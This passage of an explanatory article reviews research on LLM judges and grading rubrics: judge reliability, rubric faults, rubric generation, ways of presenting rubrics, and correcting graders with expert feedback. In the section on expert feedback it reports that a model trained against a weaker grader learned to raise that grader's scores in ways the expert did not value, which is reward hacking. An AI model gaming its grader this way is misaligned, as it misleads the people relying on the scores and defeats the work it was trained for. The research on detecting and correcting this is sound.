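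Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between the judges accounted for only 0.2%. More expensive models gave almost the same scores as cheaper ones.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the six judges grade the same answers again. The table shows the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in grades that comes from real differences between answers. A value of 1 would mean the judges were interchangeable.

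| What the judge received | Intraclass correlation | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 | |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 of full marks |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 of full marks |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability, so reliability depended mostly on the official answer. Without the official answer, the judges could still tell good answers from bad ones on a maths question they could solve themselves, but on questions where they needed it, the gaps between the six writers' scores shrank to about a third.

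Exams are a favourable case because the board has already decided what a correct answer contains. Many tasks that developers give to LLM judges, such as grading refund messages, have no official answer. Even in Lin's study, the six writers' essay scores differed by no more than 4% of full marks, whatever guidance the judges had. No person graded the essays, so the essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

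Judges can also agree with one another and all be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gave three LLM judges the same written criteria for essays by English learners. The judges matched the human label on 14% to 30% of ratings, whereas individual human raters matched the average of the other raters on 51%. The judges tended to score lower than people, possibly because the raters shared conventions that the criteria didn't mention. But the raters worked from different instructions, and the researchers rounded nearly half of the essay labels up from a halfway point. That rounding would make any judge look stricter.

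### Criteria that emerge during grading

Asking raters to write down all their unwritten conventions may not produce a full list, because people often don't know all their criteria until they see the work. EvalGen, a 2024 study by Shreya Shankar and colleagues, called this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria, and some criteria make sense only in relation to outputs they have seen.

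Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, give the example of a user who asks for a Total column on one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric requires the new column, correct totals and no changes to other sheets. It looks complete until three attempts come in:

- The first attempt calculates the totals with formulas.
- The second pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers.
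- The third uses formulas but also restyles a header on another sheet.

The first two attempts get the same score, although only the formulas will update if the sales figures change. The third attempt's score depends on whether the judge counts restyling as a change.

RubricCraft automates this discovery. Models attempt the task, and a judge grades each attempt on every criterion and cites its evidence. Another model then looks for criteria that are unfair, can't be checked or don't distinguish between attempts, and for differences between attempts that no criterion covers. A final model edits the rubric. A criterion that every attempt meets may still be useful, for example as an essential safety requirement.

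The researchers tested the method on 259 spreadsheet tasks, using outputs from three models. They counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the relevant cells matched a reference workbook. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the original workbook. RubricCraft's rubrics failed none of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's checker accepted.

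The main version of RubricCraft used attempts from only one model, so this result doesn't show that comparing attempts helps. The rubric writer also had access to the differences between the reference workbook and the original, and its first drafts did about as well as the repaired rubrics. As in Lin's exams, much of the benefit may have come from access to the answer.

A second version compared attempts from three model families, and it changed 20 rubrics that the first version had accepted without repair. AI reviewers examined 19 of these changes and judged 11 to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful. Some of the harmful changes made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made, because comparing attempts can't reveal a requirement that every attempt misses. The reviewers also found that the reference workbook was wrong on 11 of the tasks.

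Even with a better rubric, the judge still needs good evidence. It could see the results of spreadsheet formulas only because the researchers had recalculated every workbook before grading. Using RubricCraft's rubrics, the judge passed 30% to 35% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong outputs with that step and 43% to 52% without it.

### Choosing among generated criteria

Models can also generate far more criteria than a judge could use, so someone has to choose among them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs studied this problem in *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), using reviews of business and legal documents for company deals. Each of their four test tasks had an expert rubric with 58 to 73 criteria, which they withheld from their system.

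The system generated 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task. It searched the documents in several ways, such as checking each contract provision or following one company through all the files. The candidates covered 87.6% of the expert criteria on average, but the system's 60 top-ranked candidates covered only 34.9%. Sixty candidates chosen by consulting the expert rubric could have covered the full 87.6%.

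The system ranked each candidate by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours, on the assumption that a recurring requirement is probably important. This favours overlapping criteria. If the pool contains four similar items about a contract's value and one about a missing insurance certificate, the four will rank higher, although the fifth would add more to the rubric. Selection with the expert rubric avoided this by choosing, at each step, the candidate that covered the most remaining requirements.

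Asking a language model to remove weak candidates lowered the pool's score on a combined measure of coverage and relevance. Generating more candidates with existing search methods raised coverage by at most 1.5 percentage points, while each new search method raised it by 6 to 10 points.

When asked once for a rubric, the same model wrote one that covered about 78% of the expert criteria, more than twice as many as the top 60 candidates did. Karkehabadi and colleagues don't report how many criteria that rubric contained, so the comparison isn't exact. It still suggests that a developer gains little from a large pool of candidates without a good way to choose among them.

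These percentages are provisional because the model that generated the criteria also judged whether they matched the expert rubrics, and no person checked its decisions. Those rubrics aren't definitive either, so a criterion that matched nothing in them may still have been useful.

### Checking a rubric for faults

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric faults into nine types, called the RubrIc Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). They are shown here with invented examples for the refund message.

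| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The tone is appropriate", with no description of an appropriate tone |
| Ungrounded verification | "The refund went through", for a judge with no payment records |
| Several requirements in one item | "Gives the amount, the card and the waiting time" |
| Missing criteria | No item on whether the customer was eligible |
| Wrong objective | Credit for recommending another product |
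| Excessive rigidity | The reply must contain the exact words "refund issued" |
| Redundancy | Separate items for "clear" and "easy to understand" |
| Easy to exploit | One point for every order detail the reply mentions |
| Poor weighting | 60% for tone and 10% for accuracy |

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies a version of RIFT to medical benchmarks, also includes a fault called "low signal", in which a rubric gives almost the same score to responses of very different quality. The essay rubrics in Lin's study may have had this fault.

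Aich and colleagues also calculate numerical measures of a rubric's quality. For one of them, GPT-5.5 plays five experts who vote on whether each criterion is essential. The content validity ratio is:

(essential votes − half the panel) / half the panel

Four votes out of five give (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6, and two votes give −0.2. Another measure is the score a response can still get after failing one essential criterion. This would flag the earlier sodium bicarbonate rubric, which gives a high score even to an answer that omits the safe dose.

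The researchers tested whether such measures can identify faults by introducing one type of fault at a time into 60 rubrics written by human experts. A simple classifier using 17 measures identified the fault in 75.0% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the unaltered rubrics as sound and never identified the fault type called ungrounded verification.

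The classifier had an important advantage because its inputs were the changes from the original rubric, while Claude received only one version. A developer with a new rubric has no sound original to compare it with. The measures can also be misleading, since merging several requirements into one item raised the average relevance of the criteria even though it makes a rubric harder to grade with.

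Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria than to more essential ones. But GPT-5.5 simulated the panel of experts that decided which criteria were essential, so the finding may partly reflect disagreement between the model and the human experts who wrote the rubrics.

### Five ways to give a judge its rubric

A developer with a good rubric still has to decide how to present it to the judge. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

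- Single rubric: the judge receives the experts' rubric unchanged and scores the response in one call.
- Metaprompting: a language model first rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules and examples.
- List of items: the judge marks each item 0 or 1 in a separate call, and the software adds up the marks.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm sets their weights.
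- Prompt optimization: a program called DSPy tries variations of the prompt and keeps the one with the lowest error.

The last two methods used artificial examples, which one model wrote and another graded, to set the weights or choose the prompt. The researchers then measured how far each judge's scores were from the experts', as a share of the scale. These are the average errors for GPT-4.1:

| Method | School essays | Harmful requests | Biology questions | DNA-ordering tasks |
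|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| List of items | Not tested | Not tested | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6% | 23.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Prompt optimization | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

The single rubric was best or close to best on every task. Dev and colleagues suggest that the rewritten rubrics added noise and that the optimized prompts fitted the artificial examples too closely. One faulty rewrite may explain the very large errors on harmful requests. Four of the five models had almost the same error with the rewritten rubric, 43.6% or 43.7%, although their errors with the single rubric ranged from 9.8% to 14.6%. The result is therefore weak evidence against metaprompting in general.

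Grading each item in a separate call helped weaker models on the biology questions, which had up to 22 items each. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly, possibly from noise. Separate calls also prevent the interference between criteria described earlier, but a capable model didn't seem to benefit from them in this study. All the judges were models from 2024 and 2025.

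The title's advice to keep things simple applies to the method, not the rubric. The study doesn't show that a three-word rubric would have worked as well. The experts whose scores set the standard used the same rubrics as the judge, some long and specific. Rewriting a rubric could therefore move the judge away from the experts' standard, as happened when Claude models revised security checklists.

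### A fuller rubric for the refund message

The original rubric for the refund message was "helpful, accurate, concise". A fuller version, for a judge that also receives the tool log, might contain these rules:

- Accuracy: every claim about the order or the payment must match the evidence.
- Helpfulness, two points: if the refund went out, one point for giving the correct amount and one for saying when the money should arrive. If it failed, one point for saying so and one for explaining the next step.
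- Concision, one point: the reply has no more than 60 words.
- Trade-off rule: an inaccurate reply scores 0. An accurate reply scores its points divided by three.
- Evidence rule: only tool outputs count as evidence. A claim that the refund went out needs a confirmation from the payment system for this order. The assistant's own messages don't count.
- Abstention: if the log stops before the payment step or contains conflicting records, the judge answers "cannot determine" and names the missing or conflicting record. The reply gets no score until someone has checked the payment.

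If the log confirms the refund, the short reply, "I checked your order and issued the refund", earns only the point for concision and scores 0.33. The longer reply, with the amount and the waiting time, scores 1.0 if it stays within 60 words and 0.67 if it doesn't. It scores higher either way, so the rubric determines which reply is better, which the three words did not. If the log shows that the payment system rejected the refund, both replies score 0.

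The 60-word limit is arbitrary, and a reviewer using RIFT might call it too rigid, but the developer can at least see and change it.

An honest report of a failed refund can also score 1.0, so a developer who used this rubric in training would need to add a separate reward for the outcome.

The first unexpected reply could still expose a gap in the rubric. Suppose the customer was owed $60, but the assistant refunded $40 and wrote that it had "issued the refund of $40". The reply passes the accuracy rule because the stated amount matches the order's payment confirmation in the log. To catch the error, the developer would have to add a criterion that compares the payment with the amount owed, and might not think of it until an assistant made this mistake.

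### Correcting a grader with expert feedback

For some tasks, such as writing a good short story, even a long rubric would leave most of the judgment to the grader. An expert could grade the stories, but training can require on the order of 100,000 grades. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether a weaker grader could do most of this work if an expert occasionally corrected it.

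They studied two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The weaker grader and the model being trained were based on the same model.

Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. The researchers treated these gains as the maximum and measured what share of them each other method achieved. Training on the weaker, uncorrected grader achieved only 8% of the gain for stories, or about 3 points. The expert's scores rose at first, then fell as the model learned to raise that grader's scores in ways the expert didn't value.

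The researchers therefore interrupted training to correct the grader. One method revised the grader's rubric:

1. The expert grades a sample of the model's outputs and explains each score in writing.
2. A strong model uses ten of these assessments to write a rubric for the grader. The researchers generate several rubrics and keep the ones that best match the expert on other outputs.
3. The model trains against the grader, and the expert grades about 100 new outputs every 50 steps.
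4. When the expert's scores fall, training stops and the process returns to the first step.

The other method fine-tuned the grader to reproduce the expert's written assessments and scores, and updated it at fixed intervals with assessments of the model's latest outputs.

| Method | Stories: share of maximum gain | Stories: expert gradings | Plans: share of maximum gain | Plans: expert gradings |
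|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected grader | 8% | | 39% | |
| Revised rubric | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, less data | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, more data | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | Not stated |

Revising the rubric helped with stories, mostly in the first round. It didn't help with plans, where the uncorrected grader was already much better. Fine-tuning worked well on both tasks.

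Every successful method needed thousands of expert gradings. The revised rubrics for stories required about 3,000, mostly to choose between rubrics and to detect when training had gone too far. That might be practical when the expert is a language model, but it would be a large job for human specialists, whose gradings may also be less consistent with one another than a single model's. The researchers ran each method only once or twice.

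Written feedback mattered a great deal. Ye and Benton trained another story grader on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the fine-tuned grader that achieved the full gain. After every update, the expert's scores began to fall within 200 training steps. A grader trained on the written feedback alone achieved about 80% of the gain, as much as one trained on both feedback and scores.

One likely reason is that a written assessment, unlike a score of 60, can show whether a story lost marks for its plot or its clichés.

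But the grader trained on scores also produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first, which may have made them harder to exploit. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a grader that writes its own assessment but learns only from the expert's scores.
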